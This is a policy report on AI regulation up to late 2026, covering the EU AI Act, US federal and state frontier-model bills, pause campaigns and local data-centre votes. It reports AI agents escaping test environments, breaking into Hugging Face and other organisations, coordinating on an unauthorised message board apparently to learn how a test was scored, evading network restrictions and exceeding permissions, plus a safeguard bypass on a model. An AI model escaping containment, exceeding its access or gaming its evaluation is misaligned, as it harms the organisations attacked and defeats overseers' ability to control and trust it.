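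In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute, an American advocacy group, asked for the Act to cover more general systems, and national governments began drafting text on "general-purpose AI" that November. ChatGPT's release a year later made the subject urgent. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for specific duties on the models underneath such products. France, Germany and Italy opposed these duties that November and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a young company, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, that hoped to compete with OpenAI. Negotiators agreed on a compromise in December 2023.

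The table sets each step beside the model with the longest 50% time horizon on METR's tests at about that date.

| Date | Step | Strongest model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 | A few seconds |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the text | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Under 20 minutes |
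| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin | GPT-5, released five days later | 3 hours |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | Claude Mythos | 16 hours or more |

The duties on general-purpose models took effect 32 months after ChatGPT's release. Legislators could act that quickly because they were able to add a chapter to a bill they were already negotiating. If the Commission had started only when ChatGPT appeared and moved at the same pace, its enforcement powers would have begun in about March 2028.

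The date of the authoritative warning is the hardest of the four to fix. One candidate is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the EU accepted that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Counting from that date, the first binding rule on frontier models came 21 months later, in August 2025, though it was already in draft when governments signed the declaration. There is no main restraint yet, since the Act requires developers to manage risks but does not limit what they may build. No effect has been measured yet either.

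### The delay to the high-risk rules

The high-risk duties were the core of the 2021 proposal, and they will now be the last major part to apply. Companies were due to comply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. But the standards bodies fell behind in writing the technical standards companies needed for compliance, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. The Commission proposed a delay that November. The resulting law, known as the Omnibus, moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

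Nobody knows how capable the strongest model will be on those dates. If the time horizon was about a working week in November 2026 and doubles every seven months, it will be about three and a half weeks in December 2027 and seven or eight weeks in August 2028. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as it has recently, it will be about 11 weeks on the first date and a full working year on the second. The strength of the best model matters less for most high-risk uses, because unfair hiring software, like scams, harms people one at a time.

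The Omnibus entered into force only eight months after it was proposed. Besides introducing delays, legislators used it to ban AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. The EU can evidently legislate quickly when it is amending an existing law and industry wants the change.

### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Scholars of law and technology call the gap between legal and technical change the "pacing problem". The legal scholar Gary Marchant, who helped popularise the term in a 2011 book, described two causes. Legislators write rules as if current technology would stay the same, and the institutions that could update those rules have become slower.

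The British writer David Collingridge described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, governments can change its course cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies, workers and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is expensive. Acting very early avoids that expense, but a government may then regulate the wrong thing. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can reverse or correct cheaply.

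Both halves of the dilemma affected the AI Act. In 2021 few European companies had money at stake in general-purpose models, but the Commission did not foresee how important the models would become. By late 2023 their importance was clear, but two of the largest member states had companies to protect.

A law like the AI Act needs much more work after it is adopted. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes the EU as still "deep in the implementation process" more than a year after the Act entered into force, with institutions, procedures and many secondary rules to finish.

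Legislators can reduce the pacing problem by writing duties that don't mention any particular technology. The Act contains little about AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said it needed no update to deal with them, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). Her position is defensible because the duties apply to the underlying model, whatever product a company builds with it. But general wording leaves the details to officials. The European Commission has described its regulatory thinking on agents as "only preliminary", and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a month after Virkkunen's remarks.

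### Why the law counts computation

The Act depends on a number only in its compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) FLOP.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, its developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. The developer must then assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and report serious incidents. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a company can contest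 the systemic-risk label by showing that its model's abilities do not justify it. The Commission can also apply the label to a model it was not notified about.

Legislators chose computation largely because a company knows the figure in advance. Nobody can test a model's abilities before training it, but a developer has to reserve the chips beforehand. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a copy of an explanatory passage from the Act's preamble, makes this point in explaining the duty to notify early. Computation also tracked ability fairly well, and training a model at the threshold was expensive enough that the rules would spare universities and small firms. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost at tens of millions of euros. When negotiators settled on the threshold in December 2023, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra were probably the only well-known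 models above it.

### How the threshold ages

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. If a threshold is set at the level of the largest runs, they will therefore exceed it tenfold in about a year and a half. By mid-2025 Epoch had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP. In April 2026 Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that developers would probably take tens of models past that level in the following months.

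More computation also no longer reliably means a better model. Epoch estimated that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, a weaker model released less than six months earlier, because it put more of its effort into the training that follows the main run. Both models were probably above 10^25, so the Act covered both. But a threshold between them would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one, so raising the number alone may not fix the law.

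Leicht's objection that compute thresholds miss progress from later stages applies only partly to the EU's threshold. The European Commission's *Recital 111* counts computation spent on the main training run, fine-tuning, and generating artificial training data. It does not count computation used after a model is deployed, so a company can make the same model more capable without adding to the training total, by letting it reason for longer or running hundreds of copies together.

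So far the threshold has mostly become too low, which is the safer error. A threshold that is too low covers models that are no longer at the frontier, which wastes the time of companies and officials, and officials' time is scarce. In June 2026 only 40 of the 140 staff at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, worked on safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Missing a dangerous model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP would be a more serious failure. The Commission could designate such a model, but only after somebody had noticed it.

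The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Under *Article 51* of the Act, it "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. A delegated act is a rule that the Commission writes under powers in an existing law. It takes effect unless the Parliament or the national governments object within three months, a period they can extend by another three. The Montreal Protocol's procedure for tightening its cuts is similar.

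By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to using its power to change the threshold, although Bertuzzi reports that experts and EU governments had urged it to. He describes the choice as a test of how well adaptable rules fit with legal predictability. Companies that have planned around the current threshold have reason to want it left alone. Raising it would release some of them from safety duties, which would be awkward after the incidents of 2026. The law allows a change within months, so any further delay is the Commission's choice.

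### The AI Office and the 2026 incidents

The best defence of the Act's long timetable is that the EU had an authority in place when something went wrong. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, and on 30 July Anthropic said that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. Foo (2026) reports that both companies had told the Commission before going public. The AI Office's powers took effect three days after Anthropic's announcement.

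The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists powers to demand information, access models for testing, order companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The AI Office can also ask a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. The office had already spent a year talking to developers about how they assess risk, in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Without the Act, European governments would have had no specific power over frontier models when the incidents occurred and would have had to start drafting legislation.

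The office used its powers within a month. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler dates its first formal requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that is probably too late, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received them. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said that about ten developers of the most advanced models, some of them Chinese, had to answer questions on safety, and about 20 companies had to answer questions on copyright and training data.

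OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the office documents, but it found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 9 October Virkkunen called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts that advises the office, and the panel helped write further questions. The companies had to list every case in which a model had escaped containment, say whether it had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office sent a set of these questions on 6 November and had replies by the 24th. The Commission had not fined anyone by early December, when Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that it planned to open formal proceedings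 against both companies that month or in January.

The office went from gaining its first powers to nearly opening a formal case in about four months. But it acted only after the break-ins, and it still depended on what the companies chose to tell it. Virkkunen admitted in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies themselves were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. In an open letter summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), three advocacy groups and several researchers say that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, including claims about how much computation a company has used.

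Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models escaped during tests. A Commission official replied that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but that they take effect once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that this broad reading will lead to the first court fights over the Act.

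The Commission may also have a narrower argument. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) points out that Article 55, which covers models with systemic risk, requires companies to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as its sale. On that reading, the Commission would only have to show that a company had assessed the risks of its testing badly, not that the Act governs tests. If the courts reject both arguments, the EU will need another amendment before it can act on a model that escapes before release.

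## American rules for frontier AI since 2023

As of early December 2026, the United States had no federal law written for frontier AI. Presidents and agencies have issued orders and companies have made promises, and several of these measures lasted only months. State legislatures have taken longer, but three have passed laws on frontier models that have not been repealed.

### Measures that lasted months

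President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and to share the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed a standing rule for these reports in September 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI chip diffusion rule, which would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would scrap the rule, two days before companies had to start complying.

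Anthropic pledged in September 2023 to pause training more capable models whenever its safeguards were not ready for them. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, when it decided it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The shortest episode came in June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. Commerce responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls before the end of the month.

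| Measure | Began | Ended | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | January 2025 | 15 months |
| Chip diffusion rule | January 2025 | May 2025 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | September 2023 | February 2026 | 29 months |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June 2026 | Later in June 2026 | Under 3 weeks |

Changes in the technology explain little of this, although Leicht argues that they keep changing which policy tools are useful. A new president ended the first two measures, and Commerce reversed itself on the last. Competition led Anthropic to end its pledge, so AI progress was at most an indirect cause. In each case, a single president, department or company could withdraw the measure without a legislature's approval. However, most state bills still use the 10^26 threshold from the revoked 2023 order.

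### What California dropped between 2024 and 2025

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, at a computing cost of at least $100 million. Among other things, it would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass harm. AI companies fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

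Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in January 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. The Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented it as a law that would protect the public while helping the state's AI industry grow. The law's duties began on 1 January 2026, according to Introl's *Federal vs. State AI Law Showdown*.

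SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish reports on them and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns and lets the state's attorney general seek fines (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The table draws on *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compared the two bills with seven other sets of rules.

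| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully | No such duty |
| Computing providers | Must check who their customers are | No duties |
| Independent audits | Compulsory | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used one |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
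| Financial damage that counts as a catastrophe | $500 million | $1 billion |
| Loss of control over AI | Not listed as a risk | Listed as a risk |

Industry opposition explains these changes better than Newsom's stated reason for the veto, which was that SB 1047 covered too few models. Fixing that would have meant covering more models, but SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold and reserved its main duties for the richest companies. Legislators briefly considered a procedure for bringing in smaller developers, then abandoned it. They also added compulsory audits in July 2025 and removed them before the final vote.

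### New York, Illinois and Utah

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed a similar path. Legislators introduced it in March 2025 and passed it in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. By then it had lost its compulsory audits and whistleblower protections, and New York had adopted California's thresholds. According to the compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions, companies must comply from January 2027. That gives them a year from the signing, four times as long as California allowed.

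Illinois approved its own law, SB 315, in 2026. It has much the same core as the other two, but also requires an annual independent audit, a requirement that legislators in both earlier states had dropped under pressure. OpenAI endorsed the law despite the audits. The law firm Crowell & Moring judges in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that the three states have in effect created a national standard, since a company that sells everywhere must satisfy all three.

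Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, tried to make Utah the fourth state with such a law. His bill, HB 286, would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote. On 12 February 2026 the White House sent the Republican leader of the state Senate a letter calling the bill "unfixable", and it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In June Fiefia won a primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

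### The fight over preemption

The AI industry has sought federal preemption of state AI laws since at least 2025. That summer, Republicans put a ten-year ban on such laws into a large budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. The vote left states free to write their own rules for AI companies, and California and New York did so within six months.

The administration then tried to get a similar result without Congress. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC proposed a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as conflicting with federal regulation.

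None of these has the force of a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither a president nor the FTC can cancel a state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). But pressure from Washington may have worked without a court ruling. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law on AI used in important decisions about people. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026 the governor signed a weaker replacement before any court had decided the case. The sequence alone doesn't show how much the lawsuits influenced that decision, since Colorado legislators had other reasons to doubt the law, including complaints from local businesses.

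In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft AI bill on 4 June 2026. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter against the freeze. One signatory, Fiefia, later told a Washington panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If the length of task that AI agents can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about a thousandfold in three years, or 35-fold at the older rate of one doubling every seven months.

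The AI industry argues that complying with 50 sets of state rules is expensive, especially for small companies. The trade group CCIA estimates that preempting state rules would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The industry's argument is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general, because the state frontier laws exempt small companies from their main duties and New York's law largely copies California's.

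### Two bills after the Hugging Face breach

Members of Congress introduced two bills on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. One was the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had developed from their June draft. The other was the AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

The Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend, or shut down their AI systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident and fine a company up to $20 million for each day it disobeyed. State bills had dropped the idea after the veto of SB 1047, and it returned 22 months later in response to an actual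 AI escape.

As drafted, however, the bill might not cover an escape like the one at Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others, and to incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, and one of the models involved was unreleased. Lawyers have found a similar gap in the EU's AI Act.

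The FRONTIER Act is broader. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual independent audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed outside body to continuously assess whether their precautions were adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order on new evidence. Because the power covers internal use, it could apply to a model that escaped before release.

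The bill would create the first standing power in American law to stop a company from developing a particular frontier model. That power would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on those grounds. The Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to a different department, so Congress could not simply pass both bills as written.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that praised the Kill Switch Act, criticised the FRONTIER Act because its preemption clause would take effect at once and never expire, while the market in licensed auditors would take years to develop. The group also objects that companies would still decide whether to release a dangerous model, by weighing its benefits against its risks. Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois, so the bill as introduced could have suspended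 working state rules years before the federal replacement was fully running. The cigarette label law of 1965 similarly blocked state rules in exchange for a federal one.

Trahan has since moved away from that trade. On 19 November she released a new outline in which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep stricter rules. She has not published the text, and Politico has reported that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

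The breach and the warnings that followed did not lead to a vote in Congress. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that no bill had a critical mass of support by mid-September. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said AI companies could "self-police", and Trump called the alarm a "hoax". Two weeks later Trump and six technology executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary, unenforceable accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. After Anthropic reported in April that Mythos could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, White House officials had considered requiring companies to submit such models for review before release, but the order Trump issued in June made submission voluntary.

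### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Democrats will control both chambers after winning at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, but Trump can veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Most bills also need 60 votes to get through the Senate in the first place, so at least four Republicans would have to support them.

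That arithmetic favours a deal. In his March framework, Trump asked Congress for a national standard that overrides state laws, and Democrats want binding safety rules, so each side has something to trade. Trahan's November outline makes a deal harder because it proposes a federal minimum, which would give the industry much less than it asked for. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to a leadership post in November, also says he would reject a bill that capped what states could do. When AP surveyed the proposals on 4 December, lawmakers had not agreed on preemption or on which ideas belonged in a final law. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told AP she was more optimistic than a year earlier, partly because the states had raised the pressure.

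A few proposals would directly affect the pace of development. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Representative Ro Khanna plans to propose a ban on models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, until safeguards are in place. Trahan's rewritten bill is milder and would require companies to disclose such work and submit it to audits. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects Democrats to push for safety legislation but calls its scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

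The outgoing Congress could still act before it ends on 3 January. Lieu wants a vote on the Kill Switch Act, which was still in committee in late November. Limits on chip exports look more likely to pass, because House leaders of both parties support adding them to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese companies from renting them remotely. It would slow Chinese developers more than American ones.

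### Whether the small steps add up

California's rules took effect 26 months after the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023. That is an ordinary time for a first rule, a little longer than the cigarette label or the gene-splicing guidelines took. The cigarette label came quickly, but it did not lead to quick restraint of tobacco.

The speed of the later steps is more unusual. New York enacted its law three months after California, and within a year of California's law being signed, Illinois required the audits that California and New York had dropped. States tightened their smoke-free laws far more slowly. Federal legislators are now borrowing the states' definitions and thresholds, which is how an incremental strategy is supposed to work.

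The rules so far are mainly about disclosure. Companies write their own frameworks, and none of the three state laws limits what they may train. California's law had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but it sets no containment standard for OpenAI to meet. The measures that states, the EU and companies have all accepted are a "minimum common denominator", according to CSIS. It cites a 2025 Future of Life Institute review, which found that only three of seven leading companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism.

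Meanwhile, AI development did not slow. When Wiener introduced SB 1047, the best model could finish tasks that take a person about four minutes. By the time New York's law takes effect in January 2027, the best model will handle tasks of at least a working week, roughly 600 times as long, although METR has since changed the tasks it uses for this measurement. The export controls of June 2026 restricted a frontier model more than any state law has, but they lasted less than three weeks.

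The case for the state laws therefore depends on what legislators add to them, and whether federal law preempts state laws matters more here than the content of any one bill. Illinois could require audits because no federal law stopped it from going further than California. If Congress sets a minimum standard, other states can go further than Illinois, but if it sets a ceiling, any stricter rule will need the House, the Senate and the president to agree.

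## Public campaigns to slow AI and block data centres

While state legislators were writing disclosure rules, two sets of campaigners tried to restrain the AI industry more directly. One wants developers to slow or stop the training of more capable models. The other wants to keep data centres, which house the computers used to train and run AI, out of particular towns. By December 2026 the opponents of data centres had won more than two dozen binding local rules, while the campaigners against training more capable models had won none, although most Americans told pollsters that AI was moving too fast.

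### The open letter of 2023 and the breach of 2026

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted companies to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused to pause. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field. No laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5 and complained that the letter lacked technical detail. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, that July.

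The Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI that spring to make the same demand. Over the next three years, PauseAI and similar groups held small protests and lobbied legislators, while the companies kept releasing stronger models.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI believed it had isolated them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper, reported that the agents had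 also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems.

After this intrusion and others by agents from Anthropic and Meta, people inside the industry began to ask for a slower pace, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. Laboratory staff signed an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that companies coordinate on the pace of development, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company committed to a slower schedule. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down, and Trump rejected a slowdown outright, telling reporters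 that "whoever wins AI, wins".

Amodei asked for much less than the 2023 signatories did, because evaluators inside a company do not stop it from training a stronger model.

### Small marches in London and San Francisco

In February 2026 more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta to ask the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause. Pause AI UK marched again after the summer's incidents, and Yeni Şafak put that crowd at "hundreds". That estimate is too vague to show whether the incidents drew more people than the February march.

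The American crowds were smaller. About two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's San Francisco office on 20 October, according to KQED, as part of a walkout that Irreplaceable had organised in 50 cities and college campuses. On a Saturday in mid-November, a few days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping, about 150 people gathered at OpenAI. They wanted the two leaders to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities, according to an AFP report carried by the Greek news site Enikos. The organiser, Stop The AI Race, had announced rallies in about 20 cities around the world. A former software engineer in the crowd wanted a treaty because if only Anthropic slowed down, OpenAI would get ahead, and if only the United States did, China would. A student from Berkeley conceded that the movement might sound like a whisper so far, and said more people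 needed to join.

The nuclear freeze campaign filled Central Park 26 months after its founding document, while the AI pause campaign was still drawing crowds in the hundreds after 44 months. The pause campaign started with software engineers and students, whereas the freeze campaign had the support of churches and unions within a couple of years. Irreplaceable launched only in August and has union backing, so it may yet grow faster.

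### Why the laboratories paused

The laboratories stopped some of their work in 2026. The table is based on their announcements and on press reports about those announcements. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

| Announced | What the company paused | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI: internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet its tighter controls | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its highest level of hacking risk |
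| 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run of this kind, until 28 August | The Hugging Face breach |
| 31 August | Anthropic: hacking tests run with outside firms, and its riskier training environments, for several weeks | Its models' break-ins at three organisations |
| By 25 September | OpenAI: all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools | An agent evaded network restrictions during training on 20 September |

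News agencies attributed the last pause to different incidents. The Press Trust of India tied it to the escape of 20 September, and the Associated Press to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

The case that incidents caused the pauses is strong. Campaigners had been asking for a pause since March 2023 without getting one, and then four came within seven weeks, each after a specific failure or warning sign. The companies mainly stopped the activities that had gone wrong, such as letting agents use tools during training, and OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its safeguards. Campaigners who wanted to stop the race to superintelligence would have set different limits.

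Campaigners could still have had an indirect effect through safety advocates at the laboratories, because staff have some influence there. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave up a planned $25 million donation to a network that opposes strict AI rules after employees objected, according to NDTV Profit. But there is no comparable evidence that staff pressure, let alone a march, caused any of the pauses. Decades of warnings probably gave engineers a ready explanation of why an escaped agent was more than an ordinary security bug.

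Each pause depended on the company that announced it. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. Later that autumn, Hong gave real office tasks to frontier models, which by then included GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Forty votes against data centres

The campaign against data centres began as neighbourhood disputes. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of it to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led environmental groups challenged the pollution from an xAI site and the lack of public oversight. By the end of 2025, Fortune (2025) had reported a surge in projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed. On 18 July 2026, opponents held a nationwide day of protest.

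Public opinion also shifted quickly. In a January 2026 Politico poll, 37% of people said they would support a data centre within three miles of their home and 28% said they would oppose it. By the end of August, support had fallen to 24% and opposition had risen to 41%.

On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 27 of these results as new restrictions, though some accounts report 40 or more. In the other 13 contests voters rejected proposals that would have helped data centres, such as rezoning residential land in Wilmington, Ohio. Seven of those 13 votes were only advisory.

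The 27 that passed differ a great deal in strictness.

| What voters approved | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all data centres | 5 | Granville, Ohio |
| Ban with exceptions, often for smaller sites | 12 | Sunbury, Ohio, bans those above 25 megawatts |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | All in Maine |
| Public vote on large projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio, for sites above 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day |
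| Zoning rules | 2 | Both in Adams County, Ohio |
| Financial guarantees from developers who want tax breaks | 1 | Perry, Ohio |
| Statement of opposition, not binding | 2 | Both in Illinois |

Of the 27 ballot measures on data centres, 25 have legal force and only five are complete bans. One Kansas measure bans for ten years any site that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). In Maine, developers can apply again after 180 days unless the towns write new rules first.

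Ohio accounts for 21 of the 41 contests, so they are less widespread than "ten states" suggests. Even the strict measures may not affect approved projects, because state law often protects developers who already have permission. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), written by lawyers for the industry, advises developers to check the dates of their approvals.

Voters have blocked some large data centres. In Sunbury, a city of fewer than 9,000 people, more than 78% of voters backed a ban that blocked a $2 billion data centre planned by Amazon, according to Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*.

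### Why towns won binding rules first

People often oppose local data centres for reasons other than distrust of AI. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed having a data centre in their community. The researchers asked them why and report the answers in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026): 28% gave environmental reasons such as water use, 15% mentioned noise and other effects on daily life, 10% mentioned utility bills, and only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI and its makers. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* compares three pollsters' questions and finds that support falls as the hypothetical site gets closer.

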